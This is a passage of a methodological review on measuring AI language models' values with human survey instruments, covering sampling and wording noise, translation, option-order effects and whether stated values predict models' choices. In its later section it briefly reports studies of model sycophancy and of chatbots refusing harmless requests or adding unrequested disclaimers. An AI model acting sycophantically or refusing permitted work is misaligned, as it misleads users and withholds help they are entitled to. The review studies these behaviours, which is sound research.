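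A deeper limit is that people's comments differ from the ratings they would give. Hong and colleagues, who work for the company whose software they used, had GPT-4.1 predict the baseball fans' ratings from their written comments. With their best prompt, the prediction was within one point of the actual rating for 69% of fans. For comments that mentioned practical problems such as queues or parking, that share fell to 42–44%, often because fans who complained still gave a high score. In a value survey, a nurse might similarly write mostly about a rule that annoys her and still consider rules very important.

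In existing PVQ data, people ticked boxes, so applying the method only to a model would again give people and models different tests. A fair comparison also requires written answers from people, scored against the same statements.

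## Whether the results survive resampling, rewording and translation

Even with the same rating scale, researchers can get different results when they repeat a survey. The model's answers may vary by chance or because of a small change in the wording, the order of the options or the language. The choice of items also matters, because two portraits written to measure security can get different ratings. If a priority disappears when one of these things changes, it reflects the test more than the model.

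### What more repeats can average out

Suppose a researcher asks a question in *W* wordings and runs each wording *R* times. Each rating is then

rating = *θ* + *w* + *e*

where *θ* is the model's average over all reasonable wordings, *w* is the effect of the particular wording and *e* is the random variation between runs. The variance of the average rating is

Var(*w*) / *W* + Var(*e*) / (*W* × *R*)

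More repeats reduce only the second term. If *w* and *e* both have a standard deviation of half a scale point, each has a variance of 0.25, and the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 10 runs | 0.25 + 0.025 | 0.52 |
| One wording, 100 runs | 0.25 + 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| Ten wordings, 10 runs each | 0.025 + 0.0025 | 0.17 |
| 100 wordings, one run each | 0.0025 + 0.0025 | 0.07 |

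Ninety extra runs of the same prompt gain almost nothing. They also make the result look far more precise than it is, because a researcher who sees only the spread between runs will report a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. The same reasoning applies to option orders, translations and items. (A hospital that will only ever use one fixed prompt can treat its wording as given, but then the result holds for that prompt alone.)

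In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 225 short scenarios, running most models 30 times per scenario at a temperature of 0. The runs were nearly identical. The median model's thousands of answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario. They also cite an analysis by Žatuchin of the generalisability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. Increasing the number of runs from one to twenty raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

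### Noise and signal on the cultural map

An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad measured sampling noise and wording effects separately in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August 2026. They asked twelve models the ten questions used to build the cultural map on which Tao and colleagues had placed OpenAI's models. The twelve were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

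To measure sampling noise, they ran one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers from which a program starts its random draws. To measure the effect of wording, they kept the questions fixed and wrote thirty versions of the instruction in front of them. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model *m* and question *q*, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

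NSR(*m*, *q*) = (*σ*(seed) + *σ*(prompt)) / *σ*(culture)

The numerator adds the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. On the four-point happiness question, for example, GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.32 across seeds and 0.38 across prompts, while the standard deviation of the models' averages was 0.59. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.38) / 0.59 = 1.19, so the combined variation across seeds and prompts is larger than the variation between models.

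The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them. Three other pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for GPT-4o-mini, which Nguyen and Ahmad queried in the same way. Among the open models, the number of questions with a ratio above 1 ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-3B to nine for Yi-6B. The question about whether abortion is justifiable had the highest median ratio, at 1.38.

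Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed the models towards self-expression and secular values. Tone may not be the whole reason. Many of these prompts also ask for an "honest", "genuine" or "candid" answer, which may lead a model to stop imitating the average person it was told to be. The neutral prompts only say that the model is responding to a survey.

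The broad result of the original study held up, as all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map under neutral prompts, including three Chinese models from the Qwen family. It is therefore much safer to claim that a model leans towards self-expression than that it is next to Finland on the map.

They could not place the other two models because both refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined to judge homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, declined to say how proud it was of its nationality. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can backfire. In an earlier run, the researchers asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's question about the importance of God. The reworded item had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. With the original wording,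 the median fell to 0.95.

### How much the ratio depends on the models chosen

The "cultural signal" in this ratio is the spread between the twelve models. It includes every reason models differ, including response bias, and it changes with the choice of models. If the twelve had differed more on happiness, with a standard deviation of 0.80 instead of 0.59, GPT-4o's ratio would have been 0.88 with exactly the same answers. Choosing twelve similar models would have made all of them look noisy. For a comparison with people, the spread between countries on each question would be a better measure.

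Adding the two standard deviations also exaggerates the noise, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o on happiness, that gives √(0.32² + 0.38²) = 0.50 and a ratio of 0.84. Nguyen and Ahmad say they chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. When the ratios are recalculated from their published table with the square-root formula, about 37 of the 117 pairs are above 1.

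The ratio describes the noise in a single answer, which researchers can reduce by averaging over many answers. If the thirty prompts had independent effects, GPT-4o's average on happiness would have a standard error of 0.38 / √30 = 0.07. The true figure is larger, because ten prompts share each tone and averaging within a group does not remove the effect of its tone. The results are a much bigger problem for studies that use one prompt than for studies that average over a varied set.

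Anthropic's interface does not let users set a seed, and the researchers queried Claude under fixed settings, so Claude's seed variation was zero on every question by design. Its ratios therefore reflect only wording and are too low. For the OpenAI models, the researchers ran the thirty prompts at the default temperature, so the prompt variation includes some sampling noise, which the formula counts twice.

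A model's answer can also vary widely across prompts even when its ratio is low. On the homosexuality question, 25 of the other 29 prompts led Claude to give a different rating from the one it gave on the first prompt. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models as a group differed so much on this question. A researcher who used only the first prompt would have recorded a rating that Claude rarely gave.

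Stable answers aren't necessarily meaningful either. Qwen2.5-3B had a ratio of exactly 0 on seven questions, yet it and the smaller Qwen model sat much further toward the secular side of the map than the other models. Nguyen and Ahmad accept that their ratio tests reliability, not validity.

### Model order across roles, topics and languages

GYROval, published in September 2026, provides more encouraging evidence about comparisons between models. Each of its scenarios offers two defensible courses of action. Half the scenarios set obedience against emancipative values such as autonomy and equality, and the other half set sacred against secular values. A model's score is the share of its answers on the emancipative or secular side.

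Didenko and colleagues' set covers every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Eleven of the twenty models also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English items at the temperature their makers recommend.

The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed. With *n* models, *m* conditions and *S* as the sum of squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, ignoring ties, is

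*W* = 12 × *S* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 in English and 1, 3, 2 in Russian. Their rank totals are 2, 5 and 5, the average total is 4, and *S* is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. *W* is then 72 / 96 = 0.75. This sounds high, but random rankings average 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two conditions. Converting *W* to the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions avoids this difficulty:

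average correlation = (*m* × *W* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

In the example it is 0.5, and for random rankings it is 0.

The table gives this correlation for each change, followed in brackets by the highest value expected from a perfectly stable set of models. This maximum is below 1 for topics and roles because each is represented by different scenarios, and chance differences between scenarios are enough to change the order. Didenko and colleagues estimated the maximum by shuffling comparable scenarios between conditions.

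| What changed | Obedient to emancipative | Sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

All the rankings agreed more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Rankings in the middle of the table varied much more from role to role. For example, T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th on the emancipative axis in one role and 4th in another.

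The scores themselves varied widely with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative or secular answers was 57% when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. It ranged from 55% for scientific topics to 76% for family topics. Some models were far more sensitive to their role than others. On the sacred–secular axis, the score of A-vibe, another Russian model, changed by half the scale between its most extreme roles, while that of Mistral Medium 3.1 changed by less than a tenth.

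### Which claims a stable order supports

The models' order is stable enough to support claims such as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the emancipative option more often than GPT-5", but not fine distinctions between models in the middle of the ranking. GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on that axis in every role.

It is also of little help in comparing models with people, which requires the scores themselves. If people chose the emancipative or secular option in 70% of these scenarios, the average model would score 13 points below them as an agent and 10 points above them as a judge of others, so the direction of the gap would depend on the role. People's choices might change with the role too, in which case the gap could stay the same. GYROval has no human answers, so nobody has checked this.

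Another weakness is that Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios (91.5%) where their program could identify it. Two models with no values at all, one picking the second option 80% of the time and the other 55%, would score about 75% and 54%, and their ranking would hold across every topic, role and language. Position can't explain everything, since it would not make the same model's score change so much between roles. But part of the stable ranking may come from stable habits of choosing the first or second option. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and results are missing from their records. They plan to rerun some models with the options reversed.

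They conclude that their method withstands incidental changes in prompt wording, but they used one prompt template throughout, so this conclusion goes too far. Evidence from other tests is mixed. They cite work by Mizrahi and others in which changing the template gave a *W* below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks, and 15 tasks had a pair of paraphrases that ranked the models in partly opposite order. They also cite the paper on the PromptEval method, in which rankings averaged over subjects hardly changed across 100 templates.

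### What translation changes

Switching to Russian moved the scores by only about 3 percentage points on the emancipative axis and 4 on the secular one, far less than changing the role did. Ten of the eleven models moved in the emancipative direction. The Russian wording may make one option slightly more attractive, which could shift nearly all models the same way without their adopting different values in Russian. Models made in Russia did not react differently from the others. With the scenario as the unit of analysis, none of the individual shifts remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

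An earlier study by Didenko and colleagues got a very different result. They asked six models, in five languages, single questions about attitudes. The same model's answers in different languages often differed more than different models' answers in the same language. They suspect that detailed scenarios make models less sensitive to language, but this is untested because the two studies also used different values, items and models. The earlier study may be the better guide for questionnaires with short items, such as the PVQ.

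Nguyen and Ahmad tested only in English, even for the Chinese and Arabic models, so they cannot say whether AceGPT's refusals would persist in Arabic or the Qwen models' leaning towards self-expression would persist in Chinese.

### Scoring methods and option order

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities might hope to avoid these problems by reading answers in a better way. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, a different team from the one behind ValueCompass, compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey:

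- the probability of the option's label, such as "A"
- the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree"
- the share of ten sampled replies that chose each option

The second method needs a correction for length, because a longer answer has more word pieces and so a lower total probability. The researchers used perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities per word piece. They gave each option a weight of 1 divided by its perplexity and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

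The researchers varied the style of the prompt, reversed the pairing of labels and answers, and replaced the letters with other labels such as numbers. The models were mostly small and medium-sized open ones, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from families that have since released newer versions. Many final answers changed under all three methods of measuring them. Whole-answer probabilities were the most stable on average, and larger models were more stable under every method. Models that were highly sensitive to the style of the prompt also tended to be highly sensitive to changes in the options.

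The choice of which token to read as the model's answer could matter more than any of these changes. Many models treat "A" with and without a leading space as different tokens. For some models, reading the probability of one instead of the other changed more than half of the final answers.

A stable method can still be uninformative, so Shen, Singh and colleagues also tested whether each method responded to a relevant change. They added a country to the prompt and checked whether the answers moved closer to that country's survey results. Label probabilities moved closer by the largest amount for most models, while sampled replies barely changed for several, including Llama 3.1 70B. No method was best on both tests, so a study that reports only one method should explain the choice.

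The best way to correct option-order effects depends on their cause. According to Didenko and colleagues, Zheng and others found that models respond more to an option's label than to its position. When they removed the letter labels, a measure of how unevenly GPT-3.5 handled the options fell from 5.5 to 1.0. Telling a model that the order was random did not help. For commercial models that release no probabilities, the most dependable remedy is still to present each item in every rotation of its options. This takes only two queries for a two-option item, but six for a PVQ item.

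### Opinion questions and factual questions

Studies published in 2024 gave opposing impressions of how stable models' opinions are. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including one by Röttger and others, which found that paraphrases and forced-choice wording change models' answers to political and value questions. Moore and others, cited by Didenko and colleagues, found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In 2025, *Randomness, Not Representation* by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added evidence of instability. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, it tested five leading models on measures of cultural alignment and found that results were unstable, did not extend from one set of questions to others, and did not respond dependably to attempts to steer the model towards a culture.

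Kamal and colleagues asked whether opinions are any less stable than factual answers. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the World Values Survey. Their measure of consistency is the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer to a question:

*C* = times the most common answer occurs / number of versions

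| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Opinions were less stable than factual answers under every kind of change, but the difference was small for most changes of wording. This helps reconcile the earlier findings. A consistency of 0.888 under paraphrase means that about one answer in nine differs from the usual one. A researcher interested in overall patterns may call that consistent, while one interested in a single item may not.

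The consistency figures for option order look too low. A model that can reliably answer a question should choose the same answer in any position, so if the models could do this for 70% of the factual questions, their average consistency could not have been below 0.70. A figure of 0.485 would be easier to explain if the analysis had sometimes compared the letters chosen instead of the answers they stood for. Kamal and colleagues say that they tracked the correct answer through each reordering where a question had one, but opinion questions have no correct answer. Option order is probably still the largest influence, as the A-bias found by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper also names only the model families, so readers cannot tell how large or recent the models were.

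### Preferences that training has put there

Rewording tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew what a model's preference was supposed to be. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, created such preferences themselves. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers. The training text contained 25 rewordings of each question, and the test used the original wording. They measured the result by the share of the model's answers that matched group 1 among those that matched either group:

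agreement = *n*(1) / (*n*(1) + *n*(2))

The models still showed the trained preference when the questions were put in their original wording, usually more strongly than the training text did. They also showed it, though more weakly, on questions the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training text. A questionnaire can therefore detect a strong enough preference despite a change of wording, at least in small models just trained on similar questions.

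Models without a clear preference were easier to sway. One of several methods that Liu and colleagues used to disturb the trained models, called Override, was applied while the model was answering. It changed 58% of the answers from Llama models that were neutral after both their first and last stages of training, but only 2% of the answers from models that leaned Republican after both. An agreement of 0.5 may therefore describe a model whose answers change easily, so a study that finds a model halfway between two populations should also report how often its answers flip.

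### How stable people's own scores are

Some of the variation in people's own scores comes from the length of the questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha estimates how strongly scores from two equally long questionnaires with similar items would correlate. Based on the average alphas that Schwartz reports, scores from two versions as short as the 21-item PVQ should correlate at about .57, and scores from two as long as the PVQ-RR at about .77. Scores from a short and a long version should correlate at about √(.57 × .77) = .66. These correlations are estimated rather than measured, and the estimates will be somewhat low if the items deliberately cover different sides of a value.

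With a reliability of .57, one person's score is typically off by √(1 − .57) = 0.66 standard deviations. In an average over 1,000 people, this error shrinks to about 0.02. Comparing a model with a single user on the short form is therefore much riskier than comparing it with a country. But averaging over many people, or over repeated runs of a model, doesn't remove an error that the wording causes in every response.

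People's priorities also change over longer periods. Didenko and colleagues cite correlations for how well people keep their order relative to one another: 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The models they tested kept their order about as well across roles on the emancipative axis (0.65) but less well on the secular axis (0.35). The comparison favours the models because people had years to change, whereas the models faced different scenarios without further training. A fairer test would give people the same scenarios in different roles within one session.

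Using a chatbot may change people's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in one of several parallel forms of the PVQ-RR. On the second dilemma, they either talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had produced. The researchers instructed the chatbots, in a prompt that named no values, to help people think without recommending a decision.

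Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, or 0.37 to 0.51 of the comparison group's standard deviation. Most of the change came from higher ratings of self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. By the third dilemma, which involved no chatbot, the difference had almost vanished.

The study measures the effect of conversation, not of AI advice in general, because the comparison group also read AI-generated text. All three chatbots shifted participants' answers in the same direction, so a larger sample would not cancel the shift. Rahman and colleagues note earlier evidence that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report. A study that compares people with an AI assistant should therefore measure people's values before they use the assistant,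 and record whether they used a chatbot shortly before the survey.

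## Whether rated values predict what a model chooses and writes

A model's ratings can stay consistent across rewordings, translations and hundreds of repeats and still fail to predict what it does. For example, a hospital might ask a model how important rules are to learn how it will respond when a nurse asks for an exception. If the model's rating of rules is unrelated to how it handles exceptions, a close match between its ratings and the nurses' is no evidence that it will act in line with their values on the ward.

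People also act against the values they state, so a fair test of models needs a human benchmark. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite human research in which broad personality traits rarely correlated with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. People's stated intention to do a particular thing correlated with doing it at about .47. Squaring these correlations shows that broad traits rarely account for more than about 4% of the variation in behaviour, while intentions account for about 22%. Basic values are closer to broad traits because they are defined as applying across situations.

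In *Knowing But Not Doing*, people and ten models answered the 40-item PVQ and chose among responses to everyday scenarios. In both groups, the stated values corresponded only weakly to the choices. This weak link limits what anyone can infer from a PVQ score about a single decision, but it doesn't set models apart from people.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave 35 open-weight model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several formats. Twenty of the configurations had instruction training and 15 were base models. The situations came from Value Portrait, AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas and the ambiguous part of MoralChoice. Each situation has two ready-made responses, or five in Value Portrait. At a temperature of 0, each model

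- rated every response on its own, using the PVQ's six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me"
- chose between pairs of responses, with each pair in both orders
- wrote its own answer, without seeing the responses, about what should be done and why
- chose between its own answer and each ready-made response, again in both orders.

The models also filled in the 40-item PVQ.

To test whether ratings predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each pair of responses 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each of the four collections and then across the collections, so that the 3,000 AI dilemmas would not outweigh the 104 situations from Value Portrait. If ratings and choices were unrelated, the average would be 50%.

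Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate a score. Ten of them met all the requirements set in advance, and their median score was 73%. The median for all 17, calculated from the published results, was 70%. Their scores ranged from 58% for Granite 3.3 8B, a base model, to 86% for Qwen3.6 27B.

All 17 scores were above 50% in every collection and statistically significant, so the other seven can only have missed the requirement for usable answers in at least 80% of cases. "Ten of 17" therefore understates how often ratings predicted choices, at least among models that follow the answer format. Of the 18 configurations without a score, 14 were base models.

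Ties also pull the score towards 50%. If 30% of a model's pairs had tied ratings, a score of 73% would mean the model chose the higher-rated response in (0.73 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 83% of the remaining pairs. Ties may partly explain why the median was only 62% in Value Portrait, where responses often give similar advice, compared with 72–74% in the other collections.

A uniform response bias cannot explain these results, because it would shift both ratings in a pair equally, and each pair appeared in both orders. The link between ratings and choices might still have little to do with values, because a model biased toward clear, polite or cautious text would rate such a response highly and then choose it, whichever value it served. The model also rated the same responses it later chose between, and predicting choices from those ratings is much easier than predicting them from a PVQ score.

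### Comparing value profiles

To compare the formats more broadly, Chetvergov and colleagues used software to label the values in each text, ranked Schwartz's ten values for each model and format, and then correlated the rankings.

| Formats compared | Configurations | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
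| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

With only ten values, one model's correlation has to reach about .65 to be statistically significant, so the medians are more informative than any single model's result.

The correlation of 0.73 adds little to the finding that ratings predict choices. Suppose one response serves care and the other serves the rules, and a model rates them 5 and 3. Centring these ratings on their mean gives +1 and −1, so the situation adds 1 to care in the model's rating profile and subtracts 1 from the rules. Choosing the first response changes the model's choice profile in the same way, and choosing the second reverses the signs. The two profiles therefore agree whenever the model picks the response it rated higher. This holds whatever labels the software has attached to the responses, so even random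 labels would produce a high correlation.

Free answers are a more independent test, because the software has to label text that the model has just written. For individual situations, the results are much weaker than the 0.43 suggests. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the values in a model's free answer with those in the responses it had rated highly for the same situation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was only 0.07 higher, at the median, than when they paired answers and ratings from different situations. A model can thus favour security in both formats overall, even though its ratings in a given situation are almost no help in predicting which values its answer will mention.

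How often each value comes up in the free answers partly explains their near-zero correlation with the PVQ. A value's score in the free answers is roughly the share of answers in which it appears, multiplied by how strongly those answers support it on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Universalism ranked second in the PVQ but ninth in the free answers, where its average support was 0.96 but it appeared in only 4.5% of answers, giving a score of 0.04. Self-direction had average support of only 0.30 but ranked fifth because it appeared in 28% of answers. Everyday dilemmas seldom involve the welfare of all people or of nature, so universalism's low rank in the free answers probably reflects the situations more than the models' priorities.

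Power ranked last in both formats. Conformity rose from ninth in the PVQ to third in the free answers, while universalism fell.

### How much depends on the labelling software

Chetvergov and colleagues labelled the free answers in five ways, and the results differed widely. Their main method used ValueLlama, a language model that identifies whether a text supports or opposes a value. It found no value in 47% of the answers, while FULCRA, another program, found several values in 96%. ValueLlama's top value for an answer matched that of a third program, a classifier called DeBERTa, 31% of the time, and FULCRA's matched it 32% of the time.

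These disagreements can change a model's apparent priorities. Universalism ranked second from last under the main method but among the top three when DeBERTa labelled the same extracted statements. This is partly because DeBERTa detects whether a value is present, not whether the text supports it, so an answer that criticises the pursuit of power would count towards power.

People don't fully agree on the labels either. Three annotators each labelled 200 free answers, and their agreement on which values were present was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. FULCRA came closest to the majority's labels, with an F1 of 0.81 on the 91 answers available for that comparison.

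If the labelling software regularly misses one value or finds another everywhere, those errors do not average out across answers. The correlation of 0.43 between ratings and free answers could be too low because of poor labels, or too high if the software tends to assign the same values to any text. No configuration had enough labelled answers in all four collections to meet the researchers' requirements, and they treat the profile comparisons as exploratory.

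Comparing a model's own answer with the ready-made responses needs no value labels. Chetvergov and colleagues scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the ready-made response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79 across the 17 configurations with enough usable answers. A model would get this score if, for example, it chose its own answer in 86% of comparisons, chose the ready-made response in 7%, and changed its choice with the order in 7%.

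This is good evidence of consistent behaviour. However, a free answer includes reasons, while many of the ready-made responses only state an action, so the models may have preferred the free answers partly because they were fuller.

### The value-action gap

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether ratings of abstract values predict choices between actions. It used the same 56 values as ValueCompass, which has the same first author. Combining 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, gave 132 scenarios. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action by someone who holds the value and one by someone who doesn't, for a total of 14,784 actions.

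Shen and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, to state how far they agreed with each value in each scenario and, separately, to choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight prompts per task and shuffled the order of the actions. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

They report alignment rates from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and conclude that stated values and actions differ substantially. Yet ratings and choices conflicted in only 14–19% of the 7,392 combinations of value and scenario. The alignment rates are low despite this because they are F1 scores for rejected values, and the models accepted most values.

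The authors point out that random answers would score about 0.3 if both tasks produced 30% rejections. More generally, if a model rejects a share *p* of values in its ratings and a share *q* in its choices, unrelated answers would have an F1 of

2 × *p* × *q* / (*p* + *q*)

The benchmark for GPT-3.5-turbo is very different. It rejected a value in its ratings but chose the action that expresses it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times. Given its F1 of 0.18, it must have rejected the same value in both tasks about 155 times. It therefore rejected about 1,540 values (21%) in its ratings but only 191 (3%) in its choices. At these rates, unrelated answers would give an F1 of about 0.05, and the highest possible F1 is 2 × 191 / (1,540 + 191) = 0.22.

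GPT-3.5-turbo's score is thus close to its maximum. When it chose against a value, it had usually rejected that value in its rating too. Its main inconsistency was rejecting far more values when asked about them than when choosing actions. This could be because its ratings were biased low or because the actions were described attractively. Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in the opposite direction. It endorsed a value and then chose against it 903 times, and rejected a value and then chose in favor of it 203 times.

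Some of the conflicts are debatable. In a scenario about work in India, a model that had rejected social power chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep people to deadlines. Someone can choose this to get the work done, without wanting power over others. In a scenario about religion in the United States, a model that had endorsed loyalty chose to criticise fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them, a choice that honesty could explain.

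One author also reviewed 7,106 of the conflicts for potential harm and assigned a type of risk, most often discrimination, to 480 (7%). No human participants did the two tasks, so the study can't show whether the models were less consistent than humans.

### Specific intentions and broad traits

Kocielnik and colleagues studied when self-reports predict behaviour in 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They used four tasks:

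- a card game that measures risk-taking
- a test of sycophancy, in which the model faces pressure to agree with others
- a test of honesty about confidence, in which the model can revise how sure it is of an answer
- a test of implicit bias, based on how the model associates social groups with other words.

Before each task, a model answered either a Big Five personality questionnaire or questions about its behaviour in that task, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in the game. The task-specific questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which explains actions by people's intentions, attitudes and sense of control. The researchers repeated this under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and task framing, then correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour across those combinations.

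The table shows the average correlations for the specific questions, both when the model did the task in the same conversation and when it did the task in a separate one. The last column shows how closely behaviour in the two kinds of conversation agreed.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
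| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation, with correlations of .06 to .07 on the first three tasks. The specific questions had an average correlation of .40 on those tasks, which is within the human range for intentions. But in a shared conversation, the model's answers to the questionnaire can influence what it does next. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation.

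The consistency figures help explain why, because low reliability limits how strongly two measurements can correlate, as with the short and long versions of the PVQ. For honesty, consistency between sessions was .81 for self-reports and .45 for behaviour, so the limit is about √(.81 × .45) = .60, close to the observed .53. For sycophancy, behaviour in one session was unrelated to behaviour in the other, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. These limits are rough because the two sessions also differed in whether the questionnaire was present.

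The stronger a model's self-reported intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were on the implicit bias task, so self-reports would mislead anyone using them to choose a safe setting. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this result consistent with theory because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal. They therefore include negative correlations on this task among the 41 of 77 correlations they report as significant in the expected direction.

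Persona prompts made self-reports more stable between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not restore the correlation between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it. The correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

### An instrument written for models

Questionnaires designed for humans may cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about tendencies that chatbots are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 described scenarios. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, in a fresh conversation each time.

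The answers to the direct statements formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least .93, and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected 2,500 answers from the models. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, and three language models rated all of them. The last column below gives the correlation with human ratings, corrected for the unreliability of both measures.

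| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Model ratings and human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .71 |

The correlations between self-reports and human ratings averaged .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. With 25 models, each correlation is very uncertain, and even the correlation for verbosity could be zero. But the interval for the average rules out a strong general link.

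Guardedness is the most informative case because people rated it most reliably, yet their ratings did not match the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports placed it almost two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

Self-reported verbosity did not predict answer length either (correlation of .12). It correlated at .35 with how often a model offered further help, so it may reflect unrequested extras more than word count.

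Contreras also found that models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was just significant (*p* = .04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked self-reports only against language models' ratings would find support for them that human raters would not confirm.

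### Why the two studies disagree

Kocielnik and colleagues found correlations as high as .67 and Contreras found almost none, but they compared different things. Kocielnik and colleagues looked at how one model changes between settings, whereas Contreras looked at how models differ from one another. An invented example shows that the two can even point in opposite directions:

| | Self-report | Behaviour |
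|---|---|---|
| Model A, setting 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, setting 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B, setting 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B, setting 2 | 5 | 3 |

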